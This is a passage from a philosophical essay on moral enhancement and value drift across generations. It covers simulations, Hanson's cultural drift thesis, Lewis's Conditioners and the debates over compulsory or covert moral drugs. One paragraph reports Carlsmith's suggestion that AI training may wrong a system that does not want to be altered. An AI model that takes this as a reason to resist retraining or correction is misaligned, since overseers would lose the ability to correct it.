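When the imitation rate was high, most agents ended up with one of a few orientations, and the population shifted in steps from one set of orientations to another. Copying can erase differences quickly. Suppose everybody copies the same popular fisherman once a year, and he never changes. After ten years, about 35% of the original difference between any two villagers remains if r is 0.1, and about 0.1% remains if r is 0.5.

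Uniform populations can cooperate very well, but Sandberg and Fabiano consider them brittle and compare them to biological monocultures. If everyone in a village has become trusting, nobody is wary enough to resist a cheat who arrives from outside. He prospers, and people copy his cheating as they once copied trust. A village where everyone cheats has the opposite problem, because it has no honest people to restart cooperation. A mixed village will probably never cooperate perfectly, but it has both wary people who can resist cheats and honest people who can restart cooperation.

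### What the simulation leaves out

The agents have no memory and no reputations. In a real harbour, people would soon learn who cheats and refuse to deal with him, so the model may make exploitation look easier than it is. The model also has only one group, so it can't test the fear that a drug for cooperation would set villages against each other. And every agent has the same role, though a society might work better if people in different jobs had different dispositions. Sandberg and Fabiano mention the police, an example from the philosopher David Wasserman.

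For value drift, the most important thing the model omits is the power to change other people's orientations. Agents can set their own and influence others by example, but they can't drug their neighbours or design their children. In the catch-limit game, an individualist gains 3 if both players keep to the limit and 4 if he cheats a neighbour who keeps to it. If he could change his neighbours, he would therefore make them prosocial and stay as he is. A prosocial villager would also want them to be prosocial, for kinder reasons. Selfish and generous people might therefore vote for the same drug to make villagers prosocial, and others would be able to tell them apart only by seeing who refused to take it.

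### Role models among language-model agents

The agents in Sandberg and Fabiano's simulation follow a formula. *How do Role Models Shape Collective Morality?* (Liao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to play seven villagers in a valley with limited food. Each day the villagers made a plan and took one action, such as sharing food, forming an alliance, exploiting the valley's resources or robbing another villager. They then read a digest of what everyone had done, reflected on it, and updated numbers that represented how much they valued each kind of action. Liao and colleagues combined these numbers into a score from −4 (most selfish) to +4 (most prosocial).

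In the basic version, a wealthy and consistently generous elder called Yuri lived in the valley. He had 396 health points, while each follower had 24. The table shows how followers who started with selfish characters scored on average in the first five days and the last five days of a 30-day run.

| Condition | First five days | Last five days |
|---|---|---|
| Yuri is generous and successful | −0.16 | 0.88 |
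| Yuri's generosity fails | −0.65 | −0.60 |
| Followers believe they can't match his success | −0.71 | −0.21 |
| Followers don't reflect on his example | −0.61 | −0.06 |

Selfish followers seem to have cared mainly about whether generosity succeeded, much as Sandberg and Fabiano's agents copy success. But followers with prosocial characters became more prosocial in all four conditions, rising from −0.62 to 0.73 even when Yuri's generosity failed. So a good example may be less important for people already inclined to follow it.

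In another version, Yuri turned selfish on day 15 and began to rob people. Scores fell in both groups, but the prosocial followers gradually recovered while the selfish ones kept getting more selfish. This is roughly what one would expect if copying had given them similar scores without making them similar people. When a rival leader who valued power joined a generous Yuri, both groups ended up less prosocial than with Yuri alone, though disagreement between role models may still protect followers if one of them becomes selfish.

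The evidence is thin because Liao and colleagues ran each version of the simulation only three times. They also instructed the followers to treat Yuri as an important point of reference, which made some imitation almost certain. They had claimed in a preprint four months earlier that conformity can "powerfully override" people's initial dispositions, but in the published version they claim only that it can substantially reshape them. The published paper also describes a survey in which people were more likely to choose cooperation when a scenario included a cooperative role model. That fits the simulation, though people can choose differently in a survey without their dispositions having changed.

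### Hanson on drifting cultures

In Sandberg and Fabiano's simulation, removal eliminates orientations that leave people poor, and variety helps a population recover from mistakes. In *Our Big Oops* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson argues that both protections have already weakened in the real world, without any moral drugs.

He thinks humans owe their success to natural selection acting on behaviour that people copy from each other. This works only if there is enough variety and selection to keep up with changes in the environment and internal drift. Three hundred years ago, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that changed slowly. War, famine and disease often destroyed those whose customs worked badly, and neighbours took their place. Since then, these cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then into something close to a single culture among the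 world's elites. With peace and wealth, cultures now hardly ever die out. Meanwhile, the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who change customs for reasons that have little to do with whether those customs will last.

Hanson accepts that technology and business practices still improve quickly, because one person or firm can try something new and others can copy it if it works. He worries about norms that people can't easily change on their own. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* traces this worry to his view that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures.

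A society is more likely to survive ruinous customs if it has many independent cultures. Suppose a village has a 10% chance in each generation of adopting a ruinous custom. A single village has about a 35% chance of avoiding ruin for ten generations. If there are a hundred villages that make their mistakes independently, about ninety will avoid ruin in a typical generation, and their people can resettle the other ten. But if all hundred copy the same village, their chance of avoiding ruin for ten generations is again about 35%.

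According to Hanson, customs can go wrong by changing at random or by slipping back towards human nature once selection stops holding them away from it. He suggests that people are returning to the habits of foragers, with more leisure, travel and democracy, and less religion, war and self-control. If he is right, the inborn biases that can limit drift are also helping to make modern customs go wrong.

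Hanson's main evidence is falling fertility. If present trends continued, the world's population and economy would shrink, and innovation would stop. Small religious groups such as the Amish, who double about every twenty years, would eventually replace everyone else. (At that rate, a group grows about 33,000-fold in three centuries.) He expects their descendants would then build another rich, peaceful monoculture and begin to drift too.

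### Objections to Hanson

*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a broadly sympathetic essay, doubts Hanson's forecast about innovation. Hanson relies on models by the economist Charles Jones, who says that his results are not a forecast. The anthropologist Robert Boyd, who helped to found the study of cultural evolution, thinks that scientific institutions have made progress less dependent on population size. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. The essay's doubts seem reasonable, since a trend in birth rates is a poor guide to the world three centuries from now. But Hanson's claim about drift doesn't depend on the forecast, because if selection between cultures is weak, their norms can drift whether or not the economy collapses.

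*The infertility epidemic* (2025) attributes low fertility to a different cause, the spread of ideas from mind to mind. An idea may spread faster if its holders spend their time preaching it instead of raising children. In an earlier post, the same blogger argues that undirected change can't be the problem, because science and technology also change quickly without going wrong. Hanson has a fairly good answer, since he holds that individuals can test a new machine separately but can't do this with a norm that everyone shares. Both explanations may be true. Selection between cultures could be weak while selection between ideas is strong, so that values spread because they are catchy. In the fishing village, a disposition might likewise spread because its holders love to recruit others to it.

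Selection may also be more active than Hanson thinks. *Cultural Evolution*, a paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, proposes that a mismatch between inherited culture and present conditions triggers adaptation, partly through what parents pass on to their children. If people notice when an old norm no longer works, some correction can happen without a whole culture dying out. Nobody has measured how fast this happens for the kinds of norms that worry Hanson.

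*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* raises the deeper objection that if Amish culture replaces liberal culture, selection is working exactly as it should. Hanson replied in the comments that people value things about their culture that its replacement would destroy, just as Romans who liked Roman culture had reason to prevent its fall. That is a good reason to care, but it appeals to the present culture's values, not to adaptation. Hanson calls a way of life "maladaptive" roughly when it won't last, but such a way of life could still be kind and fair. He also counts activists' reforms as drift when they have little to do with survival, although some are reasoned revisions.

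Selection also works by making people suffer. Hanson says that reviving poverty, war and disease might help correct cultures but would do severe harm, and Sandberg and Fabiano's simulation relies on getting rid of the poor. Even then, selection only removes values that stop people from surviving or having successors. If the villagers became ruthless and drove every other fleet out of the bay, selection might strongly favor them, even though the change would have horrified the founders.

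## Whether it is wrong to choose the moral dispositions of later people

If selection can reward ruthlessness, people have a reason to choose their descendants' moral dispositions rather than leave them to selection. Some philosophers think humanity may have to do this to survive. Others think it would wrong later people, even if those people turned out to be kind and content.

### The case for acting

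Persson and Savulescu think people inherited a moral psychology that doesn't suit the weapons they now have. In their 2008 argument, which Harris (2010) quotes and then attacks in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, they claim that causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good. They argue that science gives ever smaller groups the means to kill millions, and that making people cleverer would speed this up. In a population of billions, a few people are bound to want to use those means unless humanity's morals improve a great deal. Persson and Savulescu conclude that if anyone ever develops safe moral enhancements, there are strong reasons to make them compulsory. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they add that traditional moral education probably won't be enough.

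Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a million people could each cause a global disaster, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. The annual chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. If enhancement made 99% of these people harmless, the annual chance would fall to about 1%, but the chance over a century would still be about 63%. Enhancement would therefore probably delay a disaster for a long time, but it would not remove the risk. Harris similarly complains that Persson and Savulescu talk of eliminating a risk that even universal enhancement could only reduce.

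Persson and Savulescu favoured compulsion because if the 1% who refused a voluntary drug included most of the dangerous people, treating everyone else would hardly matter. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* attributes this reasoning to their 2008 article, but notes that they have since moved away from such an extreme position.

Harris denies that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them. Persson and Savulescu had pointed to a gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech within minutes. Harris replies that in 2009 a passenger on a flight to Detroit helped stop a bomber and probably saved all 290 people on board. But the passenger could save them only because someone else had put them in danger, whereas a person who wants to kill can usually create the opportunity. Harris also cites the eradication of smallpox, which did enormous good, but it took a worldwide programme, and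 Persson and Savulescu are worried about what one person can do alone.

Harris is more convincing about carelessness. The astronomer Martin Rees has warned that an incompetent person could cause a disaster as easily as a malicious one, and a drug that made a virologist kinder wouldn't stop her from dropping a flask. Harris also thinks that delaying cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement is ready would lead to many deaths, because cleverer scientists might cure diseases sooner.

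Douglas's defence of moral enhancement is narrower. He argues that it is sometimes permissible for people to reduce emotions in themselves that tend to interfere with good motives, and suggests violent aggression and a strong aversion to certain racial groups as examples. Critics often object that enhancement is unfair or harmful to other people, but, as *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* explains, this is an odd objection to make about someone who is learning to treat other people better.

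Harris objects that racism usually rests on false beliefs, which education can correct. He also fears that a drug that reduces aversion would weaken the aversions people ought to have, for example to someone who has tortured a person they love. These are good reasons to be careful about which emotions to reduce, but Douglas claims only that reducing some of them would sometimes help. The greater limitation of Douglas's argument is that it concerns a man who decides for himself, so it doesn't show that a village council may decide for the village's infants.

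### What happens if nobody chooses

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that if one generation declines to influence later values, chance, natural selection and other people who are still trying will influence them instead. If the village council refuses to choose, the children will still learn from their parents, the minister and the trawler company that offers them jobs. Carlsmith doesn't see why these other people should have a better claim to influence the future than the council. He also sees no reason to prefer nature's influence in principle, since nature produced smallpox and parasitic wasps, though he grants that it can't oppress anyone the way a dictator can.

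So a council that does nothing may still be at fault. But the ordinary influences on a child are fairly weak and conflict with one another, whereas a mistake in a drug given to every infant would affect the whole village.

### Lewis and the Conditioners

C. S. Lewis made a famous case against such control in *The Abolition of Man*, three lectures from 1943 that Distributed Proofreaders Canada (2015) has republished as an e-book. His argument has roughly five steps:

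1. Power over nature is really the power of some people over others. The owners of aeroplanes, for example, can refuse to carry people or can drop bombs on them.
2. When this power is long-lasting, earlier generations hold it over later ones. People who use contraception for selective breeding decide what their descendants will be like without asking them.
3. A generation that could make its descendants whatever it pleased would dominate all later generations. Within that generation a small minority would do the choosing, so a few hundred people would rule billions.
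4. These people, whom Lewis calls Conditioners, could produce any kind of conscience. They therefore couldn't rely on conscience to tell them which kind to produce.
5. Without conscience, they would have only their impulses to act on.

Lewis concludes that the Conditioners' impulses would rule humanity, and that these impulses would depend on such things as heredity, digestion and the weather. Humanity's conquest of nature would therefore leave it under the control of natural causes. He thinks neither the Conditioners nor their subjects would be human in the old sense, though he doesn't assume that the Conditioners would be wicked or their subjects unhappy.

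Steps 4 and 5 depend on Lewis's belief in an objective moral order, which he calls the Tao and thinks the great moral traditions have all recognised. People can develop it from within, as a great poet changes a language, but they can't invent new values from outside. He therefore distinguishes initiating people into morality from conditioning them. Suppose a Roman father tells his son that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. If the father believes this and lives by it, he is initiating his son into a morality that binds them both. If he thinks it is nonsense but finds willing soldiers useful, he is conditioning his son. Lewis compares initiation to old birds teaching young ones to fly, and conditioning to a poultry-keeper raising chicks for purposes they know nothing about.

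Lewis considers this difference in motive even more important than the increase in power, though he is also glad that past educators had so little power. Locke, for example, wanted children to wear leaky shoes, and Lewis thanks "the beneficent obstinacy of real mothers" and children for defeating such plans.

However, good motives don't prevent value drift. The villagers who became so accommodating that they lost their fish to the trawlers could all have been sincere, and none of them would have been Conditioners in Lewis's sense.

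His third step also needs an extra assumption, because later generations would inherit the technology along with the values. The first generation to have it could dominate the rest only if its descendants were unable or unwilling to use it for their own ends. Lewis assumes that the Conditioners would have made sure of this in advance. In *C. S. Lewis*, Smilde summarizes the lectures and reads him as assuming a perfect genetic science, perfectly applied. With imperfect control, each generation might change the next without any of them getting what it wanted.

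### Whether the Conditioners would have anything to go on

Carlsmith distinguishes two versions of Lewis's argument. In the first, an objective morality exists but the Conditioners don't believe in it. They might then choose badly. Even if they chose well, they would see themselves as imposing their own preferences rather than passing on a standard that applied to everyone. Carlsmith takes both worries seriously, since he isn't sure that objective morality is an illusion.

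In the second version, there is no objective morality. Lewis's argument would then imply that far more people than the Conditioners act wrongly, because even the sincere Roman father would be shaping his son to suit his own preferences, as would every other parent, teacher and persuasive friend. Lewis doesn't say what these people should do instead. Even if life without objective morality would be terrible, that wouldn't be evidence that objective morality exists.

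Carlsmith also argues that people who can change their values can still be guided by the values they have now. If they asked whether to stop loving joy and start loving cruelty, they could refuse because they love joy now. Lewis thinks this is like letting the defendant act as judge, but being able to change a standard later doesn't stop anyone from using it today. As Carlsmith points out, someone with the power to redefine "dog" to mean cats could still talk sensibly about dogs.

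He seems right about this. The agent that protects its love of books reasons the same way, and Lewis gives no good reason to think people would stop caring about something once they learned how to change their feelings about it. The Conditioners would be in more danger of changing gradually, as Gandhi did with his pills.

*The Invention of Man* (Jordan 2008) gives a related reply about people who change themselves. Jordan imagines a man who likes chocolate and wishes he didn't. The man can't judge this desire without using other desires, but he needn't rely on the craving of the moment. He can consider why he likes chocolate, what part it has played in his life, how it affects others and what his friends think. Jordan believes that such knowledge leads to wiser and more coherent decisions. He adds that someone who regards benevolence as an essential human quality could make himself more benevolent,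 and so more human by his own standards.

Jordan admits that everything would then depend on the man's state of mind when he made the decision. Like Steve, the man might not want to reverse the change later. Self-knowledge is therefore most useful before the first change, because afterwards it would mostly tell him about the person he had become. Jordan chooses not to discuss the Conditioners, except to hope that people who understood their own desire for power would be less eager to dominate each other. His argument supports the man who wants to give up chocolate, but gives little support to a council that wants to change somebody else.

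### What makes influence tyrannical

Carlsmith's essay is about AI. He thinks the people who give AI systems their values might end up in roughly the Conditioners' position, and he asks whether this would make them tyrants. He imagines someone who can create either Alice, who cares only about making paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy and beauty. Creating Bob is very different from breaking into Alice's house while she sleeps and rewriting her brain until she resembles Bob. The intruder overrides what Alice wants, whereas Bob had no earlier values to override and is glad to exist. Carlsmith thinks most influence on future generations is like creating Bob, because what people do today affects who will be born.

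Carlsmith doesn't think Bob is unfree, either. Bob's creator may have known exactly what he would choose, but Bob still weighs his options and acts on his own reasons, without being coerced. Similarly, Carlsmith says, if you bake a cake, you made it even though your mother made you.

The comparison with Bob works best for choosing between embryos. An infant the council drugs already exists, but she doesn't yet have settled values to override. Carlsmith accepts that young children are partly like clay. Parents can't shape a daughter only in ways she already endorses, because there may not yet be any fact about what she endorses. This is a reasonable defence of ordinary parents, but it also implies that the council would need a much stronger excuse to drug the quarrelsome young crews than to drug babies. That is awkward, because babies would have less protection even though they are less able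 to object.

Bob's freedom doesn't settle the matter either, as Carlsmith's own example of a dictator shows. The dictator fills the future with happy copies of himself, all devoted to his regime. He hasn't rewritten anyone's brain, each copy may be as free as Bob, and none will miss the people who might have disagreed with him. What he did still seems wrong, because he made sure in advance that nobody would ever disagree with him.

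When people already have values of their own, Carlsmith thinks it matters whether they agree to the influence, understand it and can walk away. The method matters too. He is happy for other people to try moral arguments on him, but not to adjust his neurons directly. Even if there were an objective morality, he thinks, having the right values wouldn't entitle people to brainwash others into sharing them. He adds that AI developers may not be able to claim they are only creating Bobs. Their training methods repeatedly alter a system that already exists, and if that system has come to matter morally and doesn't want the next alteration, they may be treating it more like Alice.

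Carlsmith makes an exception for defending others. Suppose a Nazi is about to kill five children, and the only way to stop him without killing him is a dart that will permanently make him kind. Carlsmith thinks it is permissible to fire the dart, and better than shooting him dead. But it would be wrong to fire it at a law-abiding neighbour who stacks paperclips in her garden. This makes it hard to defend compelling everyone to take the drug, because almost everyone would be like the neighbour. According to *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths*, some people would limit compulsion to psychopaths, whom the state already punishes for their crimes. That is closer to firing the dart at the Nazi, although many psychopaths aren't about to attack anyone.

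### Habermas on genes and upbringing

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in *The Future of Human Nature* that genetic programming creates an inequality that upbringing does not. If Ines brings up her daughter to be accommodating, the daughter can one day ask her why, reject the answer and try to become tougher. If Ines instead chose genes for that trait, she would make the decision alone, before her daughter could reply, and the daughter couldn't change the genes by arguing. Habermas feared that people whose parents had designed them might be unable to see themselves as shaping their own lives, or as the equals of those who designed them. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents can reasonably assume that the child would have agreed.

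A liberal defender of enhancement can reply that nobody chooses her own genes. A daughter who gets her temperament by chance is no more its author than one whose mother chose it, and either can resist it. Early upbringing is also one-sided, since no child agrees to her first language or to what happens in her first three years.

*Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* (Pugh, 2017) discusses a principle from the philosopher Neil Levy that helps to focus this reply. Roughly, if an objection to changing someone's brain applies equally well to changing her surroundings, it should count equally against both. If Habermas's real complaint is that the daughter can't undo what her parents did, it also applies to parents who raise a child in a closed sect, but not to a genetic change she could cancel with a pill at eighteen.

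This reply answers the view that genes are special, but moral dispositions raise a further problem. If Ines chose genes to make her daughter tall, the daughter could still complain about that choice, whereas a daughter made extremely accommodating might be less inclined to complain about anything. Upbringing can have the same effect but, as Lewis noticed, much less reliably. An effective drug for making children accommodating would be more dangerous than a strict mother because it would work on nearly all of them.

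### The freedom to do wrong

Harris's best-known objection comes from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made humans "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks people deserve no credit for doing right if they are unable to do wrong. He would rather rely on education, on teaching children to imagine themselves in other people's position, and on cognitive enhancement. He says that he, like many others, would not want to give up freedom to survive, though he admits his courage might fail him.

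In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, Douglas distinguishes two possible meanings of "sufficient to have stood". If it means that people already behave well enough, it is plainly false, and Harris himself accepts that they often give in to temptation. If it means only that people are capable of behaving well, enhancement could still help them do so more often.

In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), Persson and Savulescu say they want people to feel more sympathy when there are reasons for it, not random waves of it. They believe that women are on average more sympathetic than men, yet nobody thinks women are less free. Their 2011 article argues more generally that if people can be free even though earlier causes determine everything they do, adding a drug to those causes needn't make them less free. They add that if freedom requires that nothing fully determines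 people's choices, then no drug could fully determine the choices of a free person.

This answers Harris's objection to most of the proposed drugs, since someone who finds cheating less tempting can still cheat. But this doesn't show that every change is harmless, because a motive can become so strong that a person hardly considers anything else, as happened to Steve. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) also distinguishes making people more eager to be moral from making them morally better. An eager person with bad principles may do more damage than a lazy person with the same principles.

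*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* takes the objection further, arguing that a drug that changes someone's attitudes without going through her reasoning treats her as a passive recipient, even if she agreed to take it. But a good night's sleep also makes people more patient without giving them any reasons, and few would say that it undermines their self-determination. Bypassing reason seems more worrying when other people decide what to change.

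Pugh considers a version of the freedom objection that concerns relations between people. Suppose one villager never cheats because of her natural temperament, and another because the council altered him. They may have equally few real options, but only the second is under someone else's control. Pugh thinks this version might escape a powerful criticism of Harris's, though it is harder to reconcile with Levy's principle. It is also more relevant to concerns about later generations, since earlier people would be the ones in control.

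### The God Machine

Persson and Savulescu test the value of freedom with a thought experiment about a computer called the God Machine. It monitors everyone's thoughts. When someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, it instantly changes her mind or makes her forget the idea, without her noticing. It allows lesser wrongs, such as petty theft. They don't call this moral enhancement, because it prevents certain acts without improving anyone's motives.

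Persson and Savulescu's defence draws on another of Harry Frankfurt's papers, about a person who does the right thing for good reasons. She doesn't know that a mechanism in her brain would have forced her to do it if she had been about to choose otherwise. The mechanism is never triggered, so she seems to deserve as much praise as anyone else. Harris compares her to a man who isn't free to leave a room because it is locked, though he doesn't know it is. Persson and Savulescu answer that if he wants to stay, he still stays freely.

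They are probably right about people who would never have murdered anyone. But the machine does take away a would-be murderer's freedom to decide, and they don't deny this. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* reports that they think the absence of victims outweighs this loss, which is hard to dispute when the victim would be a child. Harris objects that people would no longer learn from their moral mistakes, but people could still learn from smaller ones, and it would be grotesque to let someone torture a child so that the torturer could learn from it.

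Harris's question about who would oversee the machine is harder to answer. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review its list of forbidden acts. But they would keep some acts, such as killing innocent people who haven't consented, on the list permanently. If the assembly were about to remove one of these, the machine would change its members' minds.

The machine would now be interfering with political argument, which goes far beyond preventing murder. Even though the ban may sound safe, its designers would have to decide who counts as innocent, what counts as consent and whether killing includes letting someone die. If they made a mistake, later people might be unable even to decide to correct it. A machine built in 1750 might have treated helping a slave to escape as a serious form of theft. Designers who were more certain of that rule would have been more likely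 to make it permanent.

### Compulsion in secret

Parker Crutchfield goes further than Persson and Savulescu. In *Compulsory moral bioenhancement should be covert* (2019), Crutchfield argues that if moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, people shouldn't know that they are receiving it. Crutchfield reasons that compulsory enhancement would be a public health measure, so public health ethics should govern it, and that a secret programme would meet those standards better than an open one. In *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good* (2021), Crutchfield argues that everyone should in fact receive a morally enhancing substance, because humans currently lack the moral and cognitive abilities to deal with collective risks such as pandemics and climate change, and because they have a duty to future generations.

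Alexander Zambrano replies in *Covert moral bioenhancement, public health, and autonomy*. He questions whether public health ethics is the right framework and argues that Crutchfield overlooked two reasons why an open programme would respect people's autonomy better. Crutchfield rejects both criticisms in *It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* (2019).

Secrecy may make compulsion feel less oppressive. If the council secretly put the cooperation drug in the village's water, nobody would have to drag Ines to a clinic. But because she wouldn't know about it, she couldn't refuse it, move away or ask for an antidote. If she became too submissive, she wouldn't think to mention the water to her doctor, so the council would lose many of the reports that might have helped it notice the drug's bad effects.

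The council would also have to decide whether to drink the water. If its members drank it, their own standards would shift, and nobody else would know enough to notice. If they didn't, they would be a small, unaltered group who secretly decided what everyone else would value, which is very close to what Lewis feared.

Crutchfield's appeal to future generations also supports the opposing view. People alive today may owe their descendants protection from disaster, but may equally owe them a chance to find out what was done to them and to change it.

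### Control, motive and the ability to revise

The council could try to meet these objections by using a smaller dose, or by letting families choose among several drugs or take none. Either change would reduce the council's control, which is the problem in Lewis's first three steps, in Harris's objection to making wrongdoing impossible, and in Carlsmith's example of the dictator. But a council that wanted docile workers could still hand out small doses.

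Its members could also take the drug themselves, explain their reasons and live by the values they were promoting. They would then no longer be like poultry-keepers, which would answer the part of Lewis's argument about motive, but this wouldn't protect the village if they were sincerely wrong about those values.

Finally, the council could keep good records, tell every child about the drug and offer an antidote at eighteen. Habermas's objection is mainly about people's ability to revise what others chose for them, and so are the strongest objections to secrecy and to the God Machine's permanent rules. Yet Steve could have had an antidote too, and he didn't want it. The offer means little unless some villagers can still see why anyone would accept it. The objection that people may lose the ability or the will to reverse the change is the hardest to answer. It is also the most important for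 value drift, because later generations can recover from a domineering or selfish council if they are still able and willing to undo its work.

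## Whether the approval of changed people shows that they were improved

Suppose the village gives everyone the cooperation drug, offers an antidote a year later, and finds that almost nobody wants it. As with Steve, the drug itself may have made people unwilling to go back, whether or not the change was good, so the council shouldn't take their refusal as proof that the drug improved them.

Some invented numbers show how weak their approval may be as evidence. Suppose the council initially thinks the drug is equally likely to be good or bad, and that treated villagers would have a 95% chance of approving if it is good and a 90% chance if it is bad. Their approval should then raise the council's confidence that the drug is good only from 50% to 51%. The horror of people who lived before the change may not be much more informative, because people tend to recoil from unfamiliar values of any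 kind. If they would recoil from 90% of bad changes and 70% of good ones, their horror should raise the council's confidence that a change is bad only from 50% to 56%.

### Douglas's argument from later choices

In 2010, Douglas gave a reason to take the judgement of later people seriously. He was replying to slippery-slope arguments of this form:

1. If we take a mild step, our descendants will take an extreme one.
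2. We shouldn't bring it about that they take the extreme step.
3. So we shouldn't take the mild step.

Douglas argues that if premise 1 is true, it is evidence against premise 2. If our descendants would choose the extreme step, they probably believe that they should, and their belief is some evidence that they are right. If they are right, the extreme step may be good, in which case we have some reason to help bring it about. He uses "evidence" to mean a reason that other reasons may outweigh or cancel.

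One of his examples is an American preacher who opposed freeing the slaves because Black people might one day become governors, legislators and judges. If the preacher was so sure that later Americans would accept this, he should have asked whether they might have good reasons.

The weak point is inferring what is true from what later people believe. A meteorologist's belief that it may rain tomorrow is evidence about the weather, but a clairvoyant's belief that the world is about to end is little evidence of anything. Douglas argues that the inference works if our descendants are better placed to judge than we are, and leaves open whether being equally well placed would be enough. He thinks they will usually be better placed, because they will have lived with the mild step and heard more arguments about it.

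He allows for exceptions. If smoking one packet of cigarettes would turn a man into a regular smoker, his later smoking would not be evidence that smoking is good for him, because addiction would explain it. And some extreme steps, such as involuntary euthanasia, are so clearly wrong that knowing later people would accept them shouldn't change anyone's mind. The argument matters most in uncertain cases, such as whether doctors should avoid treating diseases genetically because people would go on to enhance healthy children.

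### Fabiano's reply

Fabiano thinks moral modification is more like the cigarettes. Experience normally makes people better judges, but a mild modification may bias people's judgment of an extreme one. After his first pills, Steve is less able to judge whether peace matters more than everything else. Crutchfield goes further in *The Epistemology of Moral Bioenhancement*, arguing that biological enhancement produces a moral psychology that violates the norms of good reasoning, whether it changes people's beliefs directly or only their motives.

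Fabiano's reply applies an exception that Douglas had already made. The reply works only if the drug makes people worse judges, and Fabiano shows only that it might. A man who feels disgust towards foreigners may judge them more fairly once a drug removes the disgust. Fabiano also sets aside modifications designed to help people see moral truths. The founders were not neutral judges either, since many of their dispositions came from evolution and upbringing rather than from reasons.

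He also has a reply that doesn't depend on who knows more. He says people want to live up to their own fundamental values, not replace them with values that a drug would give them. This may be true of Steve, but plenty of people also want to find out whether their fundamental values are mistaken. That gives them a reason to listen to people who disagree with them, including their descendants.

### Testing both on one case

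Suppose the villagers take a drug that makes them slightly more generous to the next village. Twenty years later, they vote for a much stronger version that would lead them to share their whole catch with it. By then they know that the next village returned their favours, that the feuds stopped and that nobody went hungry. This is the kind of experience Douglas has in mind. But they may like the idea of sharing everything simply because of the drug, and might have voted the same way even if the first twenty years had gone badly.

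The villagers could tell these explanations apart if some residents had never taken the drug but had lived through the same years and read the same records. Suppose 20% of both groups originally favoured sharing everything. If 70% of the treated villagers and 60% of the untreated ones now favour it, most of the shift doesn't depend on taking the drug, and Douglas's argument looks strong. If the figures are 70% and 25%, the drug probably explains most of the treated villagers' shift, as Fabiano would expect. The comparison would be imperfect because untreated villagers might simply have gone along with their neighbours.

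Douglas discusses a related objection, that if later people's choice of the extreme step is evidence for it, then people's refusal of it in a world without the mild step should be evidence against it. He answers that people in that world would lack the relevant experience. His answer doesn't apply to the untreated villagers, who have seen the drug's results without taking it.

The treated villagers might still say that the others lack the sympathy to understand. People with normal colour vision could say something similar to a colour-blind man, but they can also prove it to him. If he marks the backs of red and green cards that look identical to him, they can sort the cards correctly every time. If the drug helps villagers notice what other people feel, they should be better at guessing when fishers from the next village are frightened or in pain, and the fishers could say whether the guesses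 were right. If the treated villagers guess no better than anyone else, the drug has probably just made them care more about what everybody could already see. They might be right to care more, but their approval would be weak evidence that they are.

### Discovery, error or mere difference

Douglas's argument also depends on metaethics, the study of what, if anything, makes moral claims true. If some moral truths hold for everyone, a change in values can be a discovery or an error, and later people may know more than earlier ones. Lewis was certain that such truths exist, whereas Carlsmith is unsure.

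Douglas also considers theories on which what people should do depends on their present aims or their culture's present norms. The later villagers might then be right to share everything, while the founders were right to try to prevent it. The change would be neither a discovery nor an error, and the later vote would be no evidence of what the founders should do.

Douglas concludes that the later vote still counts somewhat in favour of sharing, because it is evidence for sharing on one plausible kind of theory and neutral on the other, and nobody knows which is correct. This seems right, but uncertainty about metaethics makes the evidence weaker. Suppose the founders are 20% confident that they should promote full sharing. If they were certain that moral truths hold for everyone, hearing about the vote would raise their confidence to 50%. If they think there is only a 40% chance that such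 truths exist, it should raise their confidence to about 32%.

Discovery and error can still make sense without universal moral truths. The founders might think they ought to follow the values they would hold if they knew all the facts and had thought carefully about them. Their descendants could then discover what the founders would have valued, or get it wrong. But they couldn't assume that people in the next village, thinking just as carefully, would arrive at the same values.

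### Whether careful thought would lead people to agree

If careful thinkers tended to reach the same values wherever they started, the village could trust its descendants as long as they kept thinking carefully. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt a strong version of this idea, that under reasonably good conditions most people with power would reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it.

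If moral truths hold for everyone, people are more likely to end up with the same moral beliefs. But the truth may seem strange or even alien, so they might not want to act on it. If moral beliefs automatically motivate people, some will avoid learning the truth, much as people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. Otherwise, some will learn the truth without acting on it.

If there are no such truths, two people who make no mistakes may still disagree. They start with different intuitions, and may also differ about how to reflect, for instance about how much to value a simple theory. Even if both became utilitarians who cared only about happiness, they might disagree about which experiences are happiest.

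Moorhouse and MacAskill don't find present agreement reassuring either. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but both are useful for almost any goal, and people may disagree more once they can pursue their final goals directly. People also adopt values under pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

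Most people have done very little moral reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who set out from the same spot and are still close together after ten metres, but may be far apart after 100 miles. People's moral views might likewise diverge as they reflect more, and might diverge even further if people could also modify themselves.

This comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers together. Even a weak anchor can stop values from spreading ever further apart, and good arguments might act as an anchor for people who think carefully. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think a nearly ideal future would require people to agree on many difficult questions, whereas the village needs much less agreement. Its people might never agree about the best possible life but still agree that everyone should be able to refuse a request.

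If a drug changes which arguments people find persuasive, those who take it may agree with one another for that reason alone. Agreement between villages that had taken different drugs, or none, would be much better evidence.

### Judging how people changed

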